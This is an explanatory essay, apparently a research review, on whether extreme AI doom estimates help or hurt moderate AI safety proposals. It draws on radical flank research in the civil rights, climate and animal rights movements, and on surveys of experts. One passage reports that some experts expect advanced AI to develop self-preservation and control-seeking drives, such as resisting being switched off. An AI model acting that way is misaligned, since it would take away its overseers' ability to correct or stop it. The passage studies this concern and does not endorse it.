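# Radical flank effects of extreme AI doom estimates on moderate safety proposals

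## What is a radical flank effect, and who is radical about AI risk?

A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its more extreme faction. Sociologists call the effect positive when support rises and negative when it falls. The radical flank is the faction that outsiders see as more extreme than the rest of the movement in its beliefs, demands or tactics.

People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) fall into similar camps. Some say that AI will probably kill everyone, and many of them give a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Others ask for limited measures such as audits, transparency duties and incident reporting. If flank effects carry over to this debate, the people with the highest estimates could be helping or hurting the case for audits. Nobody appears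 to have tested this directly by showing people different probabilities of an AI catastrophe and then asking whether they support a limited measure, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields and past episodes.

### Haines and the funding of civil rights

Jo Freeman introduced the phrase "radical flank" in 1975, in *The Politics of Women's Liberation*, to describe revolutionary women's groups that could make other feminists look respectable by comparison. The sociologist Herbert Haines later coined "radical flank effect" and did the first systematic research on it, studying the American civil rights and Black Power movements. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines describes an interaction between radicals, moderates and third parties outside the movement. The effect is judged by what happens to the moderates' reputation and effectiveness, so it can be positive even if the radicals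 achieve none of their own goals.

Haines tested the popular belief that militant Black activists had provoked a white backlash and so harmed mainstream organisations such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP). His main measure was "exogenous income", or money from outside the organisations. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, lists the sources Haines counted: individuals, churches, labour unions, foundations, corporations, social and fraternal groups, and government. His 1984 article found that the outside income of moderate Black organisations rose between 1957 and 1970, as the radical movement emerged. Four years later, in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines added legislative victories to the evidence and argued that growing radicalism had made the mainstream more successful.

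Haines had to estimate or do without nearly half of the income figures, because the Southern Christian Leadership Conference and the Congress of Racial Equality would not give him full access to their records. But his figures for moderate organisations such as the NAACP were thorough, and his argument relies mostly on those.

A harder problem is that although the two trends rose together, neither necessarily caused the other. Perhaps donors were alarmed by the radicals and turned to groups they found acceptable, which is the positive flank effect. But televised police violence against marchers could have sent money to the NAACP and recruits to the radicals at the same time. Or outside funding may have made mainstream groups more cautious, and impatient members left for radical ones. There is some precedent for funders steering a movement. *The Price of Civil Rights* traces a substantial shift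 in the NAACP's agenda to its biggest funder in an earlier period, the American Fund for Public Service. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to vary the presence of radicals and hold everything else fixed, as later controlled experiments on flanks try to do.

### Contrast and assimilation

Two ordinary habits of judgement could produce the two opposite effects. One is contrast, in which something seems less extreme when compared with something more extreme. A fifteen-minute wait feels short to someone who has just stood in line for an hour. Similarly, ExxonMobil's rejection of climate science helped BP look moderate when BP acknowledged human-caused climate change in 1997.

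The other habit is assimilation, in which people judge something as more extreme because they group it with something extreme. A waiter may give a quiet guest the same cold look as the rowdy party the guest came with. Whether people contrast or assimilate depends on whether they see two separate things or one group. A legislator who cannot tell an AI auditor from someone who wants to shut down the laboratories is more likely to assimilate.

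Radicals can also help moderates by creating a crisis that a target wants to end, which depends less on perception. When the Rainforest Action Network threatened the retailer Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples asked the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help. Publishing a probability of AI doom does not by itself put comparable pressure on anyone.

### Belief, demand and tactics

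Scholars use "radical" both for extreme views and demands and for extreme methods. For AI, it helps to distinguish three senses. A person can be radical in belief, by stating a high p(doom); in demand, by calling for a halt, meaning a ban on more capable AI or an open-ended stop to its development; or in tactics, for example by blockading an office.

People's estimates of AI doom often don't match how radical their proposals or actions are. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His proposals are much milder than that number might suggest. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that in September 2026 he asked for slower development and for independent third parties to take part in evaluating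 models. The contrast is greater for Paul Christiano. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes him as giving a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and in September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI, one of the companies building it.

A whole coalition can hold an alarming belief and still make a modest demand. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* (2023) says that AI poses a risk of extinction, but asks only that the world give this risk the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war.

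Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are radical in both what they believe and what they demand. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries that break limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. But the pair's own tactics are books, essays and interviews.

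People can also want a stop without having a high p(doom). The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in mid-September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20% saw a significant risk of it, and 48% wanted to pause AI development. Even if everyone in the first two groups wanted a pause, at least 11% of the sample wanted one without sharing their view of the danger.

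The main moderate proposals constrain AI development without stopping it:

- Transparency and incident reporting, which California's SB 53 (2025) requires of large developers.
- Written safety plans, audits and a shutdown capability, which California's SB 1047 would have required had the governor not vetoed it in 2024.
- Independent evaluation of models and a slower pace, which Amodei advocates.
- A national regulator, which the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon wants alongside slower development.

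The main calls for a halt go further:

- Senator Bernie Sanders wants an immediate pause until scientists set clear safety rules, and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans in all domains.
- The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) asks for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
- Yudkowsky wants international limits on computing power, with military force behind them.

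Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes the positions of Sanders and Bannon. Some proposals are on the boundary between radical and moderate. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, raised the possibility of temporarily restricting further capability gains if safety measures cannot keep up, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

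### The spread of estimates

Published estimates of the chance of AI doom range from almost zero to almost certain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at the high end and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who runs an AI company, at the low end. Several newer estimates date from September 2026. Soares spoke to Scripps News for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, posted a figure that the Los Angeles Times included in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave his estimate in a series of video interviews, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises in Czech.

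| Person | Estimate | Date | Event | Time span or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI | None given | Field |
| Nate Soares | No number; "the most likely outcome" | 2026 | Everyone dies | None given; the book's condition is that someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Scripps News |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | Reported 2026 | AI kills everyone | None given | Alexander |
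| Geoffrey Irving | About half | 2026 | Extinction | None given | SMARTmania |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10% to 50% | 2023 | AI destroys humanity | None given | Alexander |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | International Business Times |
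| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | Los Angeles Times |
| Yann LeCun | Under 1% | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | None given | Field |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, and someone who accepts it could give a much higher figure for the century. Christiano's 50% applies only once human-level AI exists. Someone who accepts it and thinks human-level AI has an 80% chance of arriving would put the overall risk from such AI at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Amodei's "really, really badly" might include outcomes that most people survive.

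The same probability can also refer to very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years without further safeguards. The report defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths (roughly one in 8,000 people alive) or more than $100 billion in losses.

Individual estimates are also weak evidence of how common a view is. The best-known surveys on this are by the research organisation AI Impacts. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median was 5%. Headlines at the time reported this as a 5% chance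 of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The question behind that median also covered permanent and severe disempowerment.

AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the results. The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. Respondents put the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 18.3% on average, with a median of 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% at least 25%.

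The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% probably overstates the change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and only 51% of respondents answered 10% or more. If 49% had, the median would have been below 10%. The response rate was 10%, and the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to.

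Despite the high estimates, respondents to the same survey disagreed about policy. Over the next five years, 34% preferred faster global progress, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one, though 72% wanted more safety research. Misinformation was a more common worry than extinction. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI-assisted misinformation warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

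### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out what explains the gap. Their answers fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The clusters also differed in what their members had read. Only 21% of all respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to a basic idea in AI safety that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with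 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be right, but scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field's data cannot rule this out, and neither could Haines's. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was weak, at 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Part of the pattern may also reflect profession, because about a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field had also joined.

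Field also randomly assigned respondents to read either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, but only 87 people got past this stage, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that a short warning does little to change the opinions of people who already have a settled view of what AI is.

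Other critics reject such estimates altogether. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Scripps News that scientific claims, unlike religious arguments, have to be falsifiable. Her objection would apply to a p(doom) of 10% much as it would to one of 90%.

### Radical to whom?

Haines judges how radical a group is by how much legitimacy relevant outside audiences grant its objectives, rhetoric and tactics. By that standard, whether a p(doom) estimate is radical depends on the audience. Axios observes that a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Hubinger's estimate caused a public outcry but would have been unremarkable to many of his peers. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and thinkers in the existential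 risk and AI safety communities gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

Some insiders are uneasy with such numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He stays in his job because he believes his work reduces the risk.

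Whether a demand seems radical also depends on the audience. In the Politico poll, nearly half of American adults support a pause, while President Trump has rejected a ban on superintelligence on the grounds that America should lead the AI race. Sanders may therefore look mainstream to many voters and radical to the White House. The same is true of the people in the table above. Bloomberg's journalists treated Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the most extreme form of the warning, so Hubinger looks fairly moderate beside them. A newspaper reader who first sees "over 10%" without a higher estimate for comparison may well consider all three radical.

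## Do radical activists raise or lower support for moderate groups?

Unlike Haines's donation figures, experiments can test cause and effect, because researchers randomly choose who reads about a radical group. In the experiments so far, most of them on environmental protest, a radical flank has usually either raised support for moderates slightly or made no clear difference. The radicals tend to lose far more support than the moderates gain.

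### The first experiments

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports the first experiments on the effect. The researchers recruited 2,772 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. 1,116 people read about the animal rights movement and 1,656 about the climate movement. Everyone read about a moderate activist group, whose description never changed, and a second group. The researchers independently randomized whether the second group's tactics were radical or moderate and whether its demands were.

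In the animal rights experiment, participants first read about a group whose tactics differed between versions. In the moderate version, its members held peaceful marches and teach-ins. In the radical version, they blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices, doused streets and delivery trucks with animal blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. After answering questions about this group, participants read about People Against Cruelty to Animals, a moderate group that holds demonstrations with singing and speeches outside factory farms. Participants rated how radical the moderate group's tactics and agenda seemed, how much they identified with it, and how much they supported it.

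The climate experiment had the same design. The radical group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars, while the moderate group lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and demonstrated peacefully. Simpson and colleagues preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected the data. Because theory supported either outcome, they registered a positive and a negative flank effect as rival hypotheses.

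In both experiments, one group's radical tactics raised support for a moderate group. On a 7-point scale, average support for the moderate animal rights group was 5.25 among people who had read about another group's radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had read about moderate ones. In the climate experiment, which used a 100-point scale, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31. The other group's demands had no significant effect on support for the moderates.

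To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

- Animal rights: (5.25 − 5.01) / 1.70 ≈ 0.14
- Climate: (73.15 − 69.31) / 27.8 ≈ 0.14

The effect was small and the same size in both experiments. If we picked one person at random from each condition, the person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

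In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by roughly four times as much as they raised support for the moderate group. Support for the group whose tactics varied averaged 3.94 when it used moderate tactics and 2.99 when it used radical ones, a difference of 0.95 points, or about 0.49 standard deviations. Radical tactics did not measurably change people's views on the wider cause, such as willingness to eat less meat or support for climate policies.

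### Does contrast explain the gain?

Simpson and colleagues propose a three-step process. Radical tactics by one group make the moderate group look less radical. People who think of themselves as reasonable then identify more with the moderates, and this identification leads them to support the moderates.

The averages in the climate experiment fit this account. People who had read about radical tactics rated the moderates' own tactics as less radical (14.94 out of 100, compared with 19.14 among those who had not) and identified more with the moderates (59.02, compared with 53.78). Once the researchers controlled for how radical the moderates seemed, the other group's tactics had no reliable effect of their own on support.

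But Simpson and colleagues only randomised what the other group did. They measured how radical the moderates seemed and how much people identified with them, so the evidence that these perceptions changed support is much weaker. Someone who has come to support a group for an unrelated reason may then describe it as reasonable and say that they identify with it. A drug trial can likewise show that a pill improves both sleep and mood without showing that better sleep improved the patients' mood. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite an earlier study that followed people over time. It found that identification and support each influenced the other, but that identification had the stronger effect.

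The climate data also contained a hint of assimilation, with some people apparently holding the radicals' behaviour against the moderates. Participants had estimated how much other people would approve of the moderate group. After the researchers controlled for these estimates, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative. This evidence is also weak, because people often assume that others share their opinions.

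### A larger gain and a failed replication

A second team tested the same idea before Simpson and colleagues had published their results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave participants one of three versions of an invented newspaper article about two protest groups. Both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or the larger one was peaceful and the smaller one violent. The researchers could then compare responses to the same description of the larger, moderate group when the smaller group was peaceful and when it was violent. They could also compare responses to the same description of the smaller, radical group when the larger group was peaceful and when it was violent.

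In their first study, 485 British participants read about students protesting against a university's decision to offer less sustainable food. In the violent version, the smaller group harassed people who showed no interest in its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for the moderates rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a 7-point scale, or 0.50 standard deviations, when they appeared alongside the violent group. Support for the radicals was slightly lower alongside moderates than alongside another violent group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

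The second study, on a campaign against fracking in Uintah County in the United States, had 455 American participants and found the opposite pattern. The moderates gained only 0.16 standard deviations of support, which was not statistically significant. In this version, the radicals rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Their support was 0.54 standard deviations lower beside moderates than beside another violent group.

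Dasch and colleagues report that both effects appear in both studies after adjusting for each participant's support for the other group. That adjustment is hard to trust, because the violence lowered support for the other group. A person who gives a violent group three points out of seven is probably fonder of protesters in general than a person who gives a peaceful group three points. Treating these two people as alike will make the moderates seem to gain from the violence even if they don't.

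The British result also fits poorly with the first step of the proposed chain. British readers supported the moderates more when the other group was violent, but rated them as slightly *more* extreme (2.32 compared with 2.08). If contrast raised support in Britain, it did so without making the moderates look less radical. In the American study, readers rated the moderates as equally extreme in both conditions.

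Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the moderates (0.03 standard deviations). The replication is unpublished, and Kane chose the sample size to detect an effect as large as the original one. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations requires about 1,600 people, and only the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues was that large.

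The table shows each estimate with an approximate 95% interval, which follows from the number of people in the comparison.

| Experiment | People compared | Gain for moderates, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 319 | 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
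| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 305 | 0.16 | −0.06 to 0.38 |
| Kane, United States | 127 | 0.03 | −0.32 to 0.38 |

A true effect of 0.14 is compatible with every row except the British one. The American study by Dasch and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict the one by Simpson and colleagues, although only one of the two results was significant. Kane's replication makes it more likely that the British estimate was partly luck.

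### The French experiment

The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a much larger, preregistered survey experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants were either in a control condition or read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group.

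Sample size is unlikely to explain this. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, each of the five conditions had about 1,600 people, and a comparison between two groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.14 about 98% of the time. So either French readers respond differently from the Americans in the earlier experiments, or something in the study's design affected the result.

Extreme protests also lowered the French participants' support for the activists, their willingness to join the climate movement, and their support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme protests caused larger drops.

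### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Real campaigns are harder to study because researchers rarely know in time that one is coming. In November 2022, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, knew that the climate group Just Stop Oil was about to spend a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Ostarek and colleagues published a journal article on the study in 2024.

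In the surveys, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. More importantly for the flank effect, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew the most also tended to warm the most to Friends of the Earth. Each additional point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support (p = 0.007) and 0.14 points more identification (p = 0.004).

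These effects are small. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points. At 0.09 points of support per point of awareness, that corresponds to an increase of about 0.02 points in support for Friends of the Earth. Average support rose by 0.06 points, so greater awareness of the radicals would account for about a third of the increase, even if the whole association were causal.

The protests may not have caused the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for the more moderate organisation. There was no control group that missed the protests, and the UN climate conference COP27 took place during the same fortnight. Social Change Lab thinks the conference explains why support for climate policies rose between the surveys, but not the link between the two organisations. It argues that general climate news should also have linked awareness of Just Stop Oil to support for climate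 policies, and no such link appeared. That is a fair point, but people who started reading about environmental campaigners that fortnight could have learned about both organisations and come to like the more moderate one on its merits. Social Change Lab also notes that asking about the two organisations back to back may have created some of the contrast between them.

In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) used newspaper coverage and opinion surveys to study the group's whole three-year campaign. They conclude that the campaign did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's Net Zero policies and made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue. They call its effect on support for the climate movement "more ambiguous". In their view, surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only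 "to a very small extent". This is consistent with the arithmetic above.

### Costs to the radicals and the cause

In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) report three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Participants identified less with protesters who used extreme tactics, and so supported their cause less. Feinberg and colleagues call this the activist's dilemma, because the tactics that attract attention also tend to lose support. But in two further studies, self-identified activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they expected these tactics to win the public over.

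Radical protests can make activists less popular, but it is less clear whether they reduce support for the cause. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene, 2025) describes a study by Nylund and colleagues of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. The study compared reactions to a peaceful rally with reactions to a blockade in which activists also spray-painted the building. Participants saw the disruptive activists as less moral and supported them less, but the researchers found no evidence of lower support for the wider climate movement. In the British sample, disruptive protests increased concern about climate change and intentions to act on it.

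Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, found a similar split in Germany. They showed about 1,700 people a news report in which climate activists demonstrated in a park beside the transport ministry or blocked the street next to it. In a third version, a bystander attacked the activists during the blockade. Readers disliked the blockades, but their support for the protesters' demands didn't change significantly, and the attack made no difference. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and an email list, and two thirds were men.

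None of these null results rules out a small loss. A study of 511 people will often miss an effect smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation, and a study of 1,700 people in three groups will often miss one smaller than about 0.17 standard deviations. The French experiment could detect much smaller changes and had a representative sample, so its finding that extreme protest lowers support for climate policy deserves more weight, at least for France. Losing support for its policies could matter more to a moderate group than a slight gain in its own popularity, because it is trying to pass those policies.

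### Armed groups and riots

Some of the oldest evidence on radical flanks concerns armed movements. In 2015, Chenoweth and Schock found that armed movements had no significant effect on the progress of mass nonviolent campaigns happening at the same time, according to the literature review by Dasch and colleagues. Two other studies, by Tompkins and by Belgioioso and colleagues, found positive effects on campaign progress. Tompkins also found that governments were more likely to repress a movement with a radical flank, and that the repression hit moderates as well as radicals.

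These studies have the same weakness as Haines's, since nobody assigns armed flanks at random. A failing campaign, for example, may drive its frustrated members to violence, which would make flanks look harmful. The studies also measure a campaign's progress, not public support, and a government that wants to end a crisis may make concessions whatever the public thinks.

Research on riots does measure public reactions, and it is just as divided. Dasch and colleagues cite a study by Muñoz and Anduiza in which an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement. They also cite research by Wasow suggesting that violent protests against racism led more white Americans to vote Republican. But Shuman and colleagues found that conservatives were more supportive of Black Lives Matter's main policy goals if some of the 2020 protests near them had been peaceful and some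 violent.

Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 systematic review of flank effects found that radicals can either strengthen or weaken moderates and that a negative effect seems more likely when violence is involved, according to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*. The experiments don't fit this pattern well. Simpson and colleagues described radicals who threw stones or advocated violence, and Dasch and colleagues described British radicals who hurt someone, yet the moderates gained in all three cases. One likely reason is that the invented articles clearly separated the two groups and gave each its own name. People who hear about a real riot may not know which faction started it.

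### Why the results differ

The studies differ in too many ways to say yet which difference matters most, but one candidate is the comparison condition. Simpson and colleagues and Dasch and colleagues compared a moderate group beside radicals with the same group beside other peaceful activists. Neither team tested the moderates alone. A second peaceful group may compete with the moderates for readers' sympathy. If so, part of the moderates' gain comes from removing that competition and has little to do with looking reasonable beside radicals. The French researchers compared extreme protests with a control condition that was not a peaceful march, so their moderates may not have had a competitor in the control condition. This could explain why they found no gain, and an experiment with a moderates-only condition would be an inexpensive way to test it.

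The time between hearing about radicals and hearing about moderates may also affect the result. Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may make people more likely to contrast the two groups, because participants read about the moderates within minutes of reading about the radicals. After a longer gap, people may remember only that climate activists did something outrageous and hold it against the next climate activists they hear about. The studies that found a gain in support for moderates all presented the two groups together, in the same questionnaire or article. Simpson and colleagues call for experiments that vary the gap.

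Country may also matter, though the evidence is thin. Hendrik Meyer, who studies climate communication at the University of Hamburg, suggests that blocking cars may offend Germans as deeply as violence offends people elsewhere, and thinks the Last Generation's road blockades probably did more harm than good. But the British survey found the small gain for Friends of the Earth after a week of disruption on the country's best-known motorway. Studies of Americans produced both the clearest evidence for a positive effect and Kane's null result.

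Radicals might help moderates only among people who already like the cause. In the American study by Dasch and colleagues, people with strong environmental sympathies supported the moderates significantly more when the other group was violent, while unsympathetic people did not. But the difference between sympathetic and unsympathetic people was not significant (p = 0.107). Kane found a difference in the same direction, also not significant (p = 0.134). Simpson and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents, which counts somewhat against the idea because Democrats liked the moderate groups more to begin with. Social Change Lab saw signs that Just Stop Oil made sceptics less supportive of climate policy and sympathisers more supportive, but the trend in the before-and-after comparison was weak.

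Finally, some accounts of a protest make it easier to see the two groups as one. The American article by Dasch and colleagues described the two groups as halves of a single organisation that had split over tactics, and the British article did not. That shared history may have made it harder for the moderates to gain support. Real newspapers can also separate the groups or link them. The University of Hamburg team found that the German press usually covered the school strikers of Fridays for Future in terms of their goals and the Last Generation in terms of extremism and crime, though right-wing populist outlets tended to treat all climate protest as criminal. In Britain, according to Berglund and colleagues, the government and right-leaning newspapers tried to link Just Stop Oil to the Labour Party.

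Moderates can also distance themselves from radicals. The moderate groups in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues never commented on the radicals, but the researchers expected that doing so would have increased the gain in support. *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists won more public support when they distanced themselves from the radicals.

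## Do extreme claims work like extreme protests?

Most people with a very high p(doom) write books and give interviews rather than block roads, so it matters for AI whether the small gain for moderates in the protest experiments came from the radicals' tactics or their demands. Simpson and colleagues varied the two separately. Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group, but radical demands made no significant difference.

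### Radical demands, peaceful methods

In the climate experiment, the other group's demand was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of them within one year. In the animal rights experiment, the demand was either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals and using animal products. Each demand appeared with moderate tactics for some participants and radical tactics for others. The table shows average support for the moderate group.

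| Other group's tactics | Other group's demand | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.80 |

In the climate experiment, the other group's demand had no significant effect on any rating of the moderates, including support (F = 0.14, p = 0.71). In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand led people to identify more with the moderates (p = 0.011) but not to support them more (p = 0.72).

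Simpson and colleagues suspect that, for the general public, "actions speak louder than words". A blockade has already happened, whereas a group can word its demands to make itself look good. But this can't be the whole explanation, because demands strongly affected how participants judged the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand lowered support for that group from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop caused by radical tactics.

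Alternatively, the radical demand in the climate experiment may not have been radical enough. It made the group's demands seem 26 points more radical out of 100, while the radical tactics made its tactics seem 46 points more radical. If the moderates' gain is proportional to these increases, the demand should produce a gain of about 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 from the tactics. An experiment of this size had only about a one in three chance of detecting a gain that small. The measured effect of the demand was 0.02, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.11. This is evidence against a gain as large as the one from tactics, but not against a smaller one.

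The top two rows of the table are the closest match to people like Yudkowsky and Soares, who make radical demands by peaceful means. In both experiments, the moderates did slightly better alongside a peaceful group with a radical demand than alongside a peaceful group with a moderate one, but neither difference is statistically significant. If the four conditions in each experiment had equal numbers of people, the combined gain is about 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.19. This is weak evidence, especially since nobody planned the comparison in advance, but it is a better guide to AI than the overall result, which also includes groups that threw stones. Alongside those groups, a radical demand did not help the moderates.

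### Is a probability a tactic or a demand?

A p(doom) is neither, although it has something in common with both.

The best argument for treating an extreme estimate as a tactic is that stating it can be a newsworthy act. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning, the resignation had already happened and outsiders could verify it, which is why Simpson and colleagues think tactics influence people. But these were qualities of the resignation. An estimate on its own takes little effort to publish, can't be checked for years, and does no direct harm to anyone.

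A high estimate looks more like a demand because it seems to imply one. Someone who hears a researcher put the chance of extinction at 95% will probably assume the researcher wants a halt. Some people with alarming estimates propose much milder measures, but if the public assumes they want a halt, a high p(doom) may affect moderates in much the same way as a call for one. Simpson and colleagues also suggest that people who know little about one faction may infer its demands or tactics from another's, so some listeners could conclude that the people proposing audits want a halt too.

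The main objection to this comparison is that a probability is a claim about the world, which listeners may believe. People don't learn whether the climate is warming by watching protesters throw stones. But a high p(doom) from someone they trust may persuade them that AI is dangerous. They would then have a reason to support audits, whether or not the auditors look moderate by comparison.

Persuasion could also hurt moderate proposals if it convinces people that the risk is very high. Suppose that audits would remove a tenth of the risk. Someone who believes the risk is 10% would expect audits to reduce it to 9%, while someone who believes it is 95% would expect them to reduce it to 85.5%. The second reduction is more than nine times as large, but a person who still expects to die may see audits as a distraction from halting AI development.

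A high estimate can help moderates through contrast or persuasion, which should work on different people. Contrast requires listeners who find the estimate excessive and see the moderates as the sensible alternative, while persuasion requires listeners who accept at least part of the estimate. The protest experiments mostly concern contrast, so even a perfect result from them would leave open whether high estimates help moderates through persuasion.

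### Divestment and the carbon tax

Some radical campaigns have relied mainly on ideas. In 2012, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org took up a student campaign for universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. Other climate campaigners wanted controls on carbon across the economy, but McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One". In a 2019 article in *Organization & Environment*, Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied how the campaign affected American press coverage.

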